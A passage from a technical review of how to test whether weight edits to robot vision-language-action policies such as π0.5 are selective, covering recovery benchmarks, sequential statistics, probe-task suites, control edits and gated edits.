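Ordinary trials test recovery poorly because many of them never go wrong. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations from real failures of policies on LIBERO tasks and tested whether a policy could finish the task from each one. The robot may only need to retry a grasp, or it may first have to put a displaced bowl back in position or clear an obstruction. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.6% of ordinary trials in one part of LIBERO but recovered from only 15.6% of the failures there.

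A policy's recovery rate can also change when its ordinary success rate hardly does. Adding recovery demonstrations to GR00T N1.5's training data raised its recovery rate in the same part of LIBERO from 5.7% to 11.6%, while its ordinary success rate went from 92.0% to 93.1%. An edit that harmed recovery could be just as hard to detect in ordinary trials.

Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to look for edits that would help π0.5 recover. The policy failed in 178 of 440 trials, and in 141 of those failures the gripper switched between open and closed at least six times. An obvious explanation was that this switching caused the failures, in which case an edit should suppress it.

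One of the language-model editors found that failed trials had more flips only because they lasted longer; the number of flips per step was no higher. For example, if a gripper flips once every 50 steps in every trial, a 100-step success contains two flips and a 500-step failure contains ten. The number of flips then predicts failure very well, even though flipping does no harm. Totals for collisions, slips and distance travelled have the same weakness, so a tester should also report them per step or over the same opening part of each trial.

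The editor also tested whether reopening the gripper more often would help, since a robot that has closed its gripper on nothing must open it before it can try again. An edit raised the share of relevant actions that reopened the gripper from 5% to 15%, but there was no sign that this helped, as successes went from 213 to 208 of 352. The editor ended all three recovery sessions without submitting an edit.

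### Reaching a decision with fewer trials

Graded scores can reduce the number of trials a comparison needs, because they distinguish a robot that almost finishes from one that never moves. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear can reduce the number further. However, a tester can't safely decide when to stop by running an ordinary significance test after every trial, because each additional test is another chance of a false positive.

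Snyder and colleagues solve this problem with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, N-SCORE multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the latest pair counts, and N-SCORE chooses it from earlier pairs only. The tester concludes that the new policy is better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, X does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The false-positive rate therefore stays at or below 5%, however often the tester looks. If the new policy scored 0.4 higher in every pair and ξ stayed at 0.5, X would grow by a factor of 1.2 each time and pass 20 after 17 pairs.

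Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to existing results from five simulated and five physical comparisons. The table gives the total number of rollouts. Its middle column shows the best sequential method for success-or-failure results.

| | Fixed number | Sequential, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

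N-SCORE reduced the number of simulated rollouts by about 70% and physical rollouts by 43%. An older sequential method needed 604 and 260 rollouts with the same graded scores, so most of the reduction came from combining graded scores with early stopping, which both methods do.

The saving will probably be smaller for edits that have only a slight effect. On a retained task, where the tester hopes to find no difference, N-SCORE would usually run to its trial limit without reaching a decision. Adding the largest acceptable loss δ to r₁ − r₀ before multiplying by ξ turns it into a non-inferiority test. X then grows on average if the edit does no harm, but not if the true loss is δ or more. By this report's own calculation, ruling out a 5-point loss in success this way would take roughly 700 pairs when 30% of pairs differ, about as many as the fixed-size test needs. Graded scores whose differences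 had half the variance would halve the number of pairs needed.

### False alarms from many measures

Testing many measures produces false positives, just as testing many tasks does. RoboEval's 104 comparisons cover eight tasks, with 13 measures besides success for each. If an edit did nothing, about five of 104 such comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Many of the measures overlap, so false alarms tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.95 between path length measured in joint angles, gripper position and gripper orientation. If one rises by chance, the others will probably rise too, so the three results should not count as independent confirmation. Testing one measure from each group reduces the number of tests and loses little information.

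Dividing results into subgroups creates similar problems. Zhang and colleagues tested an edit meant to help π0.5 cope with rearranged objects and changed tasks. The edited and unedited policies differed by only one success in 768 practice trials, so the editor decided to withdraw the edit. But on 1,484 held-out trials, successes rose from 868 to 890 (p = 0.045). Most of the gain came from trials in which objects looked different, while success with rearranged objects fell from 28.0% to 27.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not correct their subgroup tests for the number of comparisons, so the gain with altered objects may be an unplanned improvement or luck.

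As with success rates, a tester should establish a noise floor for each measure and repeat suspicious results on new starts. The tester should also choose one or two main measures before the trials and decide how large a change in each would matter, because with enough trials even a delay of two control steps becomes statistically significant.

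## Choosing the probe tasks

A household robot may meet far more situations than anyone can test, so a tester has to choose a sample, and that choice can determine the result. An edit will look selective if the tester picks only tasks the edit could not have affected, or tasks the policy already fails.

### A suite in layers

A good suite starts close to the target and works outwards. For the cube-and-banana repair, it might look like this:

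| Layer | Example probes | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of the target | The same instruction with the objects in new places | Whether the repair works beyond the recorded cases |
| Rewordings | "Put the block then the banana in the bowl" | Whether it generalises |
| Boundary cases | "Lift the cube then put the banana in the bowl" | Whether the robot now takes the cube to the bowl regardless |
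| Tasks that use the edited component | Carrying other objects, or letting go of one picked up by mistake | Side effects that the wording would not suggest |
| Distant tasks | Opening a drawer, stacking bowls | General damage |
| Hazardous situations | Carrying a knife, or a hand reaching into the bowl | Rare changes that could hurt someone |

A language model can write the rewordings, but each one needs to be checked to make sure it still describes the same task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), one model wrote ten candidates for each task and style. A second model, which saw only the original instruction and the candidate, removed any candidate with a different meaning.

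The tester should also run the unedited policy on each rewording. In Abbas and Seraj's experiments, the policy succeeded from 57 of 64 held-out starts when told "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl". That wording leaves little to repair, so it belongs in the retained set, where the success rate should stay at about 89% after the edit.

Boundary cases can follow the pattern in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which starts a policy from the same scene with the usual instruction, a rewording of it, and the instruction for a different task. A selective edit improves performance on the rewording without changing behaviour on the other two. Testing the different task matters because an edit can make the rewording work by pushing the policy towards one task for many instructions, including some that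 mean something else.

Choosing tasks that use the edited component requires knowing what that component does. Two of Abbas and Seraj's language-model editors, working on different tasks, independently found the same two units that respond to the word "left". One editor strengthened these units to make the robot put a mustard bottle in the left bin. The obvious probes for that edit are other instructions containing "left", such as putting a cube to the left of a bowl.

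Probe tasks are harder to choose for the cube-and-banana repair, because it acts at input positions that every task has. A quick way to rank candidate tasks is to replay a few recorded inputs from each and measure the extra output xΔW relative to the layer's normal output. The tasks with the largest values should go into the suite first, although a large internal change does not always alter the robot's actions.

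A guess about how the edit works can suggest further probes. If the repair makes the robot persist with whatever it is holding, as Abbas and Seraj suspect, the robot may be slower to let go of the wrong object. A tester could check this by starting rollouts with the wrong object in the gripper. Three other edits had a similar side effect. They were meant to help the robot distinguish a yellow block from a Rubik's cube with a yellow face, but they also suppressed its useful tendency to back away from the Rubik's cube after touching it. Each edited policy succeeded in 21 of 64 trials, compared with 28 for the unedited one.

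Testing hazardous situations takes many more trials than testing the other layers. Ruling out an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without an accident. Starting each simulated rollout just before the dangerous moment makes it more practical to run that many.

### The trial on 15 other tasks

Abbas and Seraj ran the cube-and-banana repair on 15 other tasks. The table lists them by the unedited policy's success rate.

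| Task | Pairs | Unedited successes | Edited successes | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube right of bowl | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Pick up flat box | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Grab a bagel | 32 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Marker in mug | 32 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Yogurt into bowl | 32 | 3 | 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Cube left of bowl | 64 | 8 | 36 | 33 / 5 |
| Mustard into bin | 32 | 7 | 12 | 11 / 6 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | 64 | 22 | 44 | 31 / 9 |
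| Stack three cubes | 32 | 14 | 19 | 9 / 4 |
| Stack yellow on red | 32 | 14 | 17 | 9 / 6 |
| Block tower | 32 | 15 | 14 | 7 / 8 |
| Stack bowls | 32 | 19 | 21 | 8 / 6 |
| Butter on raisin box | 16 | 14 | 10 | 0 / 4 |
| Banana onto plate | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Cube into bowl | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 / 0 |

The gains on the eyeglasses and on "left of the bowl" are 34 and 44 percentage points. Both first appeared in practice trials and appeared again on the held-out starts shown here, so they are very unlikely to be luck.

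Abbas and Seraj also correctly report that no difference on the other 13 tasks is significant and that the repair did no detectable harm, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. On four of those tasks, the unedited policy never succeeded, so the repair had no successes to break. On the yogurt task, the unedited policy succeeded three times. If the repair had broken all three successes and fixed nothing, the exact McNemar test would have given p = 0.25. With nothing fixed, the repair would have to turn six successes into failures for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

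That leaves eight tasks on which a significant loss was possible. Across them, successes rose from 115 to 125 in 208 pairs, a gain of about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −3.5 to +13), so the repair probably didn't cause a large average loss. Adding the other five tasks narrows the interval to between −2 and +8, but this adds little evidence of safety because the extra 160 pairs contained only three successes that the repair could have broken.

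The evidence on any single task is much weaker. With 32 pairs, a tester can reliably detect only changes of about 27 points or more, and three of the tasks had just 16 pairs. For seven of the 15 tasks, Abbas and Seraj compared the repaired policy with an earlier run of the unedited policy instead of a new one, so differences between sessions could have hidden a small loss or made it look as if there was one.

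The wording of the instructions poorly predicted where the repair would help. "Left of the bowl" and "right of the bowl" differ by one word, yet the repair raised successes from 8 to 36 of 64 on the first and left them at 0 of 32 on the second. Performance on picking up eyeglasses improved greatly, although that instruction has little in common with the target instruction.

The result for "right of the bowl" does not prove that the repair left behaviour on that task unchanged. Abbas and Seraj suspect that something else goes wrong first. The repair may have changed how the robot carries the cube without producing any successes, and a count of finished tasks would not show that change.

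### Floor and ceiling effects

An edit can hardly lower the success rate on a task the policy nearly always fails (a floor effect) or raise it on a task the policy nearly always completes (a ceiling effect).

Zhang and colleagues' first check of their 65-row edit to π0.5's word table did not show a clear benefit, partly because of a ceiling effect. The unedited policy failed on only 19 of the 200 reworded instructions. The edit fixed six of those failures and broke two successes, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.29). The gain was clear on the full set of 765 instructions, where the unedited policy failed 105 times.

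For finding harm, tasks near the ceiling have an advantage. Few results vary by chance, so a handful of new failures stands out. This works well if the edit breaks a certain share of starts outright, but much less well if it slightly weakens a skill the policy has to spare. Suppose an edit makes every attempt a little harder, cutting the odds of success by about 40% on every task. The number of pairs that would detect this with 80% probability, if the two runs in each pair are independent, depends heavily on the starting point:

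| Success before | Success after | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | about 1,700 |
| 50% | 38% | about 260 |
| 98% | 97% | about 2,600 |

A suite should therefore include several tasks at which the policy succeeds perhaps 30% to 70% of the time, and some at which it nearly always succeeds. A short survey of the unedited policy is enough to find them. Abbas and Seraj surveyed 15 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and the policy succeeded at most once on six of them. Those six included all five tasks on which the success rate later proved too low for any drop to be significant.

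The sixth, "left of the bowl", produced the largest gain. Tasks with scores near the floor are therefore worth keeping to find unplanned improvements, but a tester should not count them as evidence that the edit did no harm.

Testers can often adjust a task's difficulty. Yang and colleagues varied two simple tasks in which the robot puts a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when they moved the objects by up to 20 cm, and in 62.5% when they moved them by up to 30 cm. Moving the wrist camera lowered its success to 60%. If a policy almost always succeeds at a task, changes like these make it possible to measure improvement as well as decline, but they also change what the task tests. If an edited policy does worse with the camera moved, it may have become more sensitive to the camera's position rather than worse at handling bananas.

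When a task's success rate is at or near zero, the tester can start the rollout later, with the object already in the gripper, or record the last stage the robot reaches. Clearer instructions may also help. Across Yang and colleagues' 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials with the default instructions and 15.3% with vague ones.

### Robustness benchmarks as probes

Robustness benchmarks alter familiar tasks and measure whether a policy still succeeds. Researchers designed them to compare policies, but a tester can also run the same trials before and after an edit and count how many change from failure to success and how many from success to failure. A low score after the edit is a side effect only if the edit caused it.

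*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO's simulated household tasks, sorted into five levels of difficulty based on the results of four policies. Each variant changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the object layout, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the instruction. The levels help a tester avoid tasks that a policy almost always fails or almost always completes, but the hard variants may differ from policy to policy. π0, for example, succeeds on 85.0% of the variants with altered lighting but only 6.0% of those with an altered starting pose, so an edit could do little further damage on the latter.

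*RoboSeed* (2026) runs one rollout for each LIBERO-Plus variant, so a change in a single variant's result may be noise. It also points out that the categories differ in difficulty and composition. If an edit lowers success more with altered cameras than with altered lighting, the reason may be that the camera variants were harder to begin with.

Probe tasks can vary widely and still be irrelevant to the edit. Zhang and colleagues checked their word-table edits on 360 trials from the six LIBERO-Plus categories that do not alter the instruction. The trials covered cameras, lighting and many other variations, but none of the instructions contained an edited word fragment, so there was almost no chance of finding a side effect.

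Fei and colleagues also found that a policy can pass a test of rewordings by ignoring the instruction. In one part of LIBERO, the policy OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene, the policy usually still went for the original object, and its success rate dropped almost to zero. An edit that made a policy ignore its instructions could therefore leave its score on rewordings unchanged, or raise it. Probe tasks that leave the instruction blank or name a different object would detect this.

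In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction with "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. Their benchmark changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings or the task itself. The changed tasks make good boundary cases because the robot has to do something new in a familiar setting. The tester should record which task the robot completes, as well as whether it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 often did the scene's original task instead of the new one. An edit could change that tendency without changing the success rate.

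Floor effects are a serious problem with this benchmark. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks nearly always failed when Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' positions or the task. π0.5 did somewhat better in Zhang and colleagues' held-out trials, succeeding in 28% of those with changed positions, 26% with changed tasks and 96% with changed wording. A tester could raise the success rate by moving the objects less, since Zhou and colleagues found that it falls as the displacement grows.

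*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which runs 200 rollouts for each kind of change in each part of the benchmark. If 30% of rollout pairs differ, 200 pairs are enough to reliably detect a change of about 11 percentage points.

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of wording, using 4,092 rewordings of the instructions for ten tasks that share one starting scene. The policy can't tell from the images which task to do, so it can't succeed consistently by ignoring the instruction. The rewordings vary the action and the object separately. "Fire up the stove" changes the verb, "turn on the cooktop" changes the noun, and "the stove is still off" only hints at the request. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.6% with the original instructions to 71.4% with the rewordings. Across the policies in the study, renaming objects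 reduced success the most.

This separation would help a tester find out what a language edit did. For example, the 65-row edit changed both nouns and verbs, and a tester could use the benchmark to see which changes helped. The overall average is less useful for this, because 2,963 of the 4,092 rewordings change both the action and the object, and only 259 change the object alone, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

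Kim and colleagues also compared the path of each failed rollout with the average successful path for the same task. About 92% of π0.5's failures strayed far from that average, which suggests that the policy was attempting the wrong task rather than doing the right one badly. Repeating this comparison after an edit could help distinguish misunderstood instructions from damaged movements. But the benchmark contains no new scenes, and all its rewordings keep the original meaning, so it can't test whether an edit has made the policy treat different requests as the same.

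A good result on one of these benchmarks does not guarantee a good result on another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, the policy with the highest score on LIBERO-Plus ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para.

Abbas and Seraj took their tasks from RoboLab, a simulator and benchmark that tests policies on 120 tasks they were not trained on. It can vary the wording of instructions, the clutter on the table, the lighting, the cameras and the objects' positions. Yang and colleagues label each task by the abilities it needs, which helps with choosing probes. π0.5 succeeds in 65.7% of trials on counting tasks, 43.8% on tasks whose instructions contain words such as "and" or "or", and 10.0% on tasks that depend on how an object is meant to be used. For the cube-and-banana repair, the "and" tasks are close to the target, and their success rate has room to rise or fall.

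Yang and colleagues ran ten trials per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. A tester would need many more trials to judge an edit on one task. RoboLab's tasks also mainly involve rigid objects on tabletops, so they could easily miss damage to cloth folding or delicate force control.

The evidence that RoboLab predicts real performance is encouraging but limited. It ranked four policies in the same order as a benchmark on physical robots did, but two random rankings of four policies would match 1 time in 24. The policies' success rates in simulation also ranged widely, from 3.4% to 28.0%, so the matching order gives little indication of whether a 5-point effect of an edit would carry over to a real robot.

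### The format of the instruction

Small differences in how a test presents an instruction can affect a policy's behaviour more than an edit does. The reference instructions in LIBERO-Plus can include leftover scene information after the task, such as "view 0 0 100 2 354 initstate 0". Zhang and colleagues ran two policies on the same 210 trials with and without this text.

FastWAM, a world-action model (one that combines a video network with an action network), succeeded in 70.0% of trials with the plain instructions and 48.6% with the extra text. Testing the unedited policy with one format and the edited policy with the other would have made a harmless edit seem to cause a 21-point loss or gain.

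π0.5 succeeded in 186 of the 210 trials with either format. Even so, removing the extra text turned nine failures into successes and nine successes into failures. Chance variation is a possible explanation, but probably not the main one. In the same study, hundreds of paired trials in which the word-table edits could not affect the policy produced almost no flips. The format probably changed what π0.5 did from some starts, with gains and losses that happened to cancel.

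An edit can also help in only one format. An early edit meant to make FastWAM ignore the extra text raised successes from 334 to 359 of 700 with the text present, but only from 291 to 293 of 420 without it. The editor withdrew this edit after it failed a check on reworded instructions.

A tester should save the exact text that reaches the policy, including capital letters, punctuation and anything the software adds, and use the same text for both versions. If the robot's users will type instructions in several formats, the suite should include each format as a separate probe.

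### Weighting by use and by harm

A plain average gives every probe task the same weight, although a robot may do one of them daily and another once a year. If the owner has records of what the robot does, the tester can weight each task's side effect by its share of use:

weighted side effect = Σ wₓ · (side effect on task x), with the weights wₓ adding up to 1

Weighting each probe task by how often the robot does it estimates how much the owner will notice the edit, but a dangerous change can barely affect the weighted average. Suppose a robot tidies toys in 990 of every 1,000 jobs and carries a hot pan in the other 10. An edit raises the chance of dropping a toy by 1 percentage point and the chance of spilling the pan from 1% to 3%. The weighted average increase is 1.01 points. It would have been 0.99 if the edit had not affected the pan.

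Weighting by harm means multiplying the expected number of extra accidents of each kind by how bad that kind of accident is. The edit causes 9.9 extra dropped toys and 0.2 extra spills per 1,000 jobs. If one spill is as bad as 500 dropped toys, the extra spills do about ten times as much harm as the extra dropped toys.

The figure of 500 is a judgement, and another person might choose 50 or 5,000. The tester should choose the weights before seeing any results and publish each task's unweighted result so that others can apply different weights. RoboLab, for example, lets users set their own weights for the events in its graded score.

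Even well-chosen weights can let an improvement on one task outweigh a danger on another. An edit that makes a robot much better at tidying could pass overall while making it more likely to burn someone. Serious hazards should therefore have their own limits, which no improvement elsewhere can offset.

### Keeping the probes hidden

The person making the edit needs to know its intended scope, including which behaviour to preserve, but should not see the individual probe tasks. Someone who has seen them can adjust the edit until the policy does well on those tasks, even as it gets worse at similar ones.

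Zhang and colleagues gave their language-model editor 4,986 practice variants but no list of the held-out ones. Abbas and Seraj ran seven editors without access to the web or one another's notes, and scored their edits on starts none of the editors had seen. Hidden starts prevent editors from tuning an edit to particular positions of the cube, but they all belong to the task the editor was trying to repair. Testing for side effects requires some hidden probes from other tasks.

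It also helps to hide whole kinds of probe from the editor. Zhang and colleagues drew their practice and held-out instructions from the same benchmark, so an editor could learn from the practice set what sort of rewording to expect in the held-out set. A tester could instead let the editor practise on synonyms and keep indirect requests, such as "the stove is still off", for the final test.

A language model may have read public benchmarks during training. Kim and colleagues chose not to test whether training on a language model's rewordings would help, because the rewordings might overlap with their benchmark. New probes written by someone other than the editor reduce the risk of such overlap.

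A task also stops being an independent probe once its inputs are used to build the edit. Abbas and Seraj made a version of the cube-and-banana repair with 160 additional keys from five other tasks, pairing each key with a correction of zero to minimise the edit's effect on those tasks. This version still worked, succeeding in 24 of 32 practice trials, compared with 3 for the unedited policy. But good results on those five tasks would show only that the protection worked where they had applied it, so a search for side effects would have to use other tasks.

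## Control edits and the place of an edit in the network

Paired trials can show that an edit changed a robot's behaviour, but not how. The explanation matters for selectivity because it predicts where else the edit will act. Suppose the cube-and-banana repair worked only because any disturbance to the network makes the robot less likely to let go. Then the explanation that the robot misread the instruction would be wrong, and any probe tasks based on it would be poorly chosen.

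A control edit tests such an explanation by matching the real edit in most respects but differing in the one the explanation depends on.

| Control | What it keeps from the edit | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The place and size of the change | Any change of this size helps |
| Reversed edit | The place, size and trigger | Disturbing the robot at this moment helps, whichever way the edit pushes |
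| Full replacement | The choice of what to change, and towards what | The finer adjustments add nothing |
| Known-good instruction, unedited policy | Nothing | The policy lacked the skill and the edit supplied it |

### Controls for the cube and the banana

Abbas and Seraj built their random control by splitting the repair in each layer into 72 input directions, 72 matching output directions and a strength for each pair. They kept the strengths and replaced the directions with random ones. On 64 held-out starts, the policy succeeded 9 times with the control edit and 50 times with the real repair. The unedited policy succeeded 13 times in one run and 9 in another, so the size of the weight change does not explain the gain.

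The random control is weaker than it looks, because two equally large weight changes can disturb the network by very different amounts. An edit built from a single key k has its full effect when the input is k. A random direction in the layer's 16,384-dimensional input space typically overlaps with k by only 1/√16,384, or 1/128, so a random edit would change the layer's output by about 1/128 as much. The difference is harder to calculate with 72 keys, but the random control probably disturbed the policy much less than the repair did. A reversed edit would change the layer's output by the same amount as the repair on the same inputs, but Abbas and Seraj did not report one.

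Other evidence does support the explanation. The unedited policy already had the skill, since it succeeded 57 times from the same starts when given the clearer wording. The repair also reproduced 104% to 114% of the wording's effect on the internal vectors in every layer of the action expert, without changing the expert's weights. If the robot's owner can change the instruction, the clearer wording is also an alternative to the edit, because it works at least as well and can't affect any other instruction.

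Random edits can serve as controls for side effects too. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), three edits to a small language model lowered its accuracy on one type of problem from 88% to 80–84%. Random edits gave 82–90%, so much of that drop could be chance or the effect of any small disturbance. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides each edit's locality score by the score for removing the same number of randomly chosen components. On the language model Qwen-3-8B, one method of choosing components scored 6.7 times the random score, and another scored 0.9 times.

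Abbas and Seraj ran their random control only on the cube-and-banana task, so it is unknown whether a random edit would also have helped with the eyeglasses, though it seems unlikely.

### Controls for the 65-row edit

As a control, Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 word rows the same distances in random directions. The policy reads each row whole, so the control disturbs the network's input as much as the real edit does. Success on the 765 held-out instructions fell from 86.3% to 85.2%, with 7 trials changing from failure to success and 15 from success to failure (p = 0.13). The control used only one random draw.

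The full-replacement control kept GPT-6 Astra's choice of words and destinations but moved every row all the way. Success rose to 90.5%, compared with 92.0% for Astra's partial moves. Of the 763 pairs compared directly, 20 succeeded only with the partial version and 9 only with the full version (p = 0.061), so it is unresolved whether the partial moves help. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size would require about 1,400 pairs, but the held-out set contained only 765 instructions.

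Full replacement also broke more trials, 10 compared with 4. We would expect this if moving a word only part of the way preserves some of its other uses, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The control also does not show that any list of synonyms would work, because it uses the list that Astra worked out from the policy's failures. Zhang and colleagues did not test a list that a person had compiled independently.

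Another control tested the length and direction of each edited row separately. In replays of the 20-row edit, changing only the lengths left the actions as far from the reference as before (ρ = 1.00), while changing only the directions reduced ρ to 0.34, close to the 0.37 for the whole edit.

A prediction written down in advance can partly serve as a control. A language-model editor predicted that its edit would shift the robot's first movements towards the yellow block in a task that required stacking it on a red one. The edit raised successes from 12 to 16 of 32, but Abbas and Seraj report no such shift beyond ordinary variation between runs. A half-strength version produced 11 successes. Without the prediction, the four extra successes could have been mistaken for support for the editor's theory.

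### The Siemens repairs

Coelho and Solowjow, at Siemens, looked for recognisable, recurring failures. In one task, the hammer swivels in the gripper, the strike lands 2 to 4.5 cm from the block, and the robot freezes. In another, the closed gripper hovers a few centimetres above a bell. Claude Opus 5.5 recorded the action expert's internal activity at such moments and looked for a pattern that identified them.

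It then rewired two near-silent neurons, about 6,000 parameters in all, to push the arm towards the block or the bell. These neurons had done almost nothing on the tasks checked, whereas overwriting an active neuron would destroy whatever it did before.

Three repairs worked on new scenes. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed / broken | Earlier successes broken |
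|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit block with hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 / 13 | 13 of 113 (11.5%) |
| Press bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 / 1 | 1 of 262 (0.4%) |
| Put objects in basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 / 37 | 37 of 342 (10.8%) |

An exact McNemar test gives p below 0.001 for each gain. After a missed hammer strike, the robot recovered 48% of the time instead of 22%. Two other repairs did not work. One lowered the gripper's approach to a can as designed, but success rose only from 38% to 41% in 200 scenes, which is not statistically significant. The edits for pressing a switch did not reach the final test.

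After each of the hammer and basket repairs, the policy failed in about one in nine of the scenes it had already solved. Some of those failures are probably due to chance. Coelho and Solowjow matched the scenes and the policy's noise but report no rerun of the unedited policy, so nobody knows how many successes would have become failures after a harmless change of similar size.

The controls support the intended mechanism. Random edits of the same size to the same neurons made no consistent difference. On the first 100 bell scenes, reversing the edit so that it lifted the gripper raised hovering failures from 4 to 19 and cut successes from 91 to 64. Reversing the basket edit made the gripper close about 5 cm short of the object instead of 3 cm and cut successes from 70 to 34 of 100. Reversing the hammer edit moved the hammer the wrong way and removed the gain.

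The reversed edits also show that the corrections act less narrowly than they would if the neurons responded only when the robot was stuck. Reversing the effect of the bell neurons turned at least 27 successes into failures, and the basket reversal turned at least 36. The bell neurons must therefore be active in many ordinary attempts, presumably because the gripper is just above the bell at some point in every attempt to press it.

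Coelho and Solowjow report scores for each edit only on its own task. Their results show that the repairs worked and how much they broke within the target tasks, but not how they affected the retained set. The small number of edited parameters doesn't rule out side effects there. The neurons' earlier inactivity doesn't either, because the edit gave them new input weights and they may now respond in situations where they didn't before.

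The missing test would take fairly little work. The hammer and bell repairs start from the same policy, so a tester could run each repair on the other's scenes, where the unedited policy's results are already known. Replaying recorded inputs from many other tasks would show which tasks activate the rewired neurons, and rollouts should start with those tasks.

### The same repair in different places

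Abbas and Seraj made the cube-and-banana repair in several parts of π0.5, including the vision-language model, the action expert, and the action head, which is the last matrix in the expert and turns its internal vector into joint and gripper commands. They used the same six recorded releases and the same clearer wording each time. A language-model editor working separately produced the gated version in the bottom row. All versions were tested on the same 64 held-out starts.

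| Place of the edit | Values changed | Successes | Fixed / broken | Gripper closes in first chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | – | 2% |
| Vision-language model | 450 million | 55 | 50 / 0 | 2% |
| Vision-language model, smaller version | 248 million | 41 | 38 / 2 | 2% |
| Vision-language model and action expert | 506 million | 43 | 41 / 3 | 2% |
| Action expert | 60 million | 20 | 20 / 5 | 52% |
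| Action head | 8,056 | 0 | 0 / 5 | 94% |
| Action head, gated | 1,024 | 30 | 28 / 3 | 9% |

The broken counts are weak evidence of damage because the unedited policy had only five successes to lose, and an independent rerun would probably lose four or five of them. The last column is better evidence because nothing is within reach that early. The action-expert edit also increased grabs of the wrong object from 2.89 to 4.52 per trial.

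One reason for the damage is that the correction has to be much larger in the action expert than in the vision-language model. The expert multiplies the output of each MLP step by a set of scaling factors, many of them below 0.05, so a weight change has to be large to have much effect. The typical change was about as large as the layer's existing weights, compared with 1.7% of their size in the vision-language model.

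Another experiment on π0.5 is consistent with this. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) split the policy's internal vectors into features, only a few of which are active at once, and silenced one feature at a time. In the vision-language model, this lowered the success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points on average. In the action expert, silencing features that were highly active or changed at key moments cut the success rate from 96% to between 0% and 15%, while silencing random features left it between 73% and 96%. The losses were nearly the same on the tasks used to pick the features and on other tasks, which suggests that many tasks share these features.

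Silencing a feature is cruder than repairing a fault, though, and the action expert still works after some changes. When Jin and colleagues amplified a feature there by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and still succeeded in all 30 trials. They had picked that feature at random, so a random control can also change behaviour.

Editing the vision-language model was the most effective placement but not the most selective. In 32 practice trials per task, this edit raised successes at picking up eyeglasses from 14 to 25 and at putting the cube left of the bowl from 4 to 20. With the gated head edit, successes were 12 and 1. Abbas and Seraj count the gains in favour of editing the vision-language model, but under the definition of selectivity even beneficial changes like these are side effects. The gated edit achieved about half of the intended gain without a detectable change on either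 task, although a change of 20 points could easily go undetected with 32 pairs.

This comparison covers one task and one rewording, so it does not prove that the vision-language model is always the best place to edit. Finding where a network computes something may not show where to edit it, so placements have to be compared directly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, in language models, the layers where a standard tracing method located a fact had no relation to the layers where editing it succeeded.

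### How a gate limits an edit

A gate is a part of an edit that detects whether the current situation needs the correction. Without a gate, the correction also acts in any situation that resembles the target situation.

Suppose an internal vector has two components. The first is 3 whenever the arm is at work, and the second is 1 only when the robot is about to drop the cube early. An early release is then (3, 1), and an approach to the banana is (3, 0). An ungated edit uses the early release itself as its detector, so its strength at the banana is

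(3 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

The correction that holds the gripper closed acts at 90% of full strength during the banana approach, when the gripper needs to stay open. A gated edit instead uses a detector g that outputs 1 for the early release and 0 for the banana approach. These two conditions give g = (0, 1), which ignores the component the two situations share.

The real edits to the action head behaved similarly. The ungated edit changed the signal that drives the gripper by −1.09 at early releases and −1.10 at approaches to the banana. The gated edit changed it by −1.46 and −0.15, respectively. Its editor had chosen a detector that outputs 1 on early releases and 0 on correct releases over the bowl, first approaches, and decisions from the banana stage.

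A gate is only as good as its counterexamples. A situation that resembles none of them may still trigger the correction, and a simple detector like this one also applies part of the correction in intermediate cases. Passing the detector's output through a neuron can add a threshold. GPT-6 Astra did this in its edit to make FastWAM ignore leftover scene information:

gate(x) = GELU(32(u·x − 1)) / 32

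The GELU function is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for positive ones, so the gate stays almost shut until u·x reaches 1. The 

product u·x measures how much x resembles the unwanted text.

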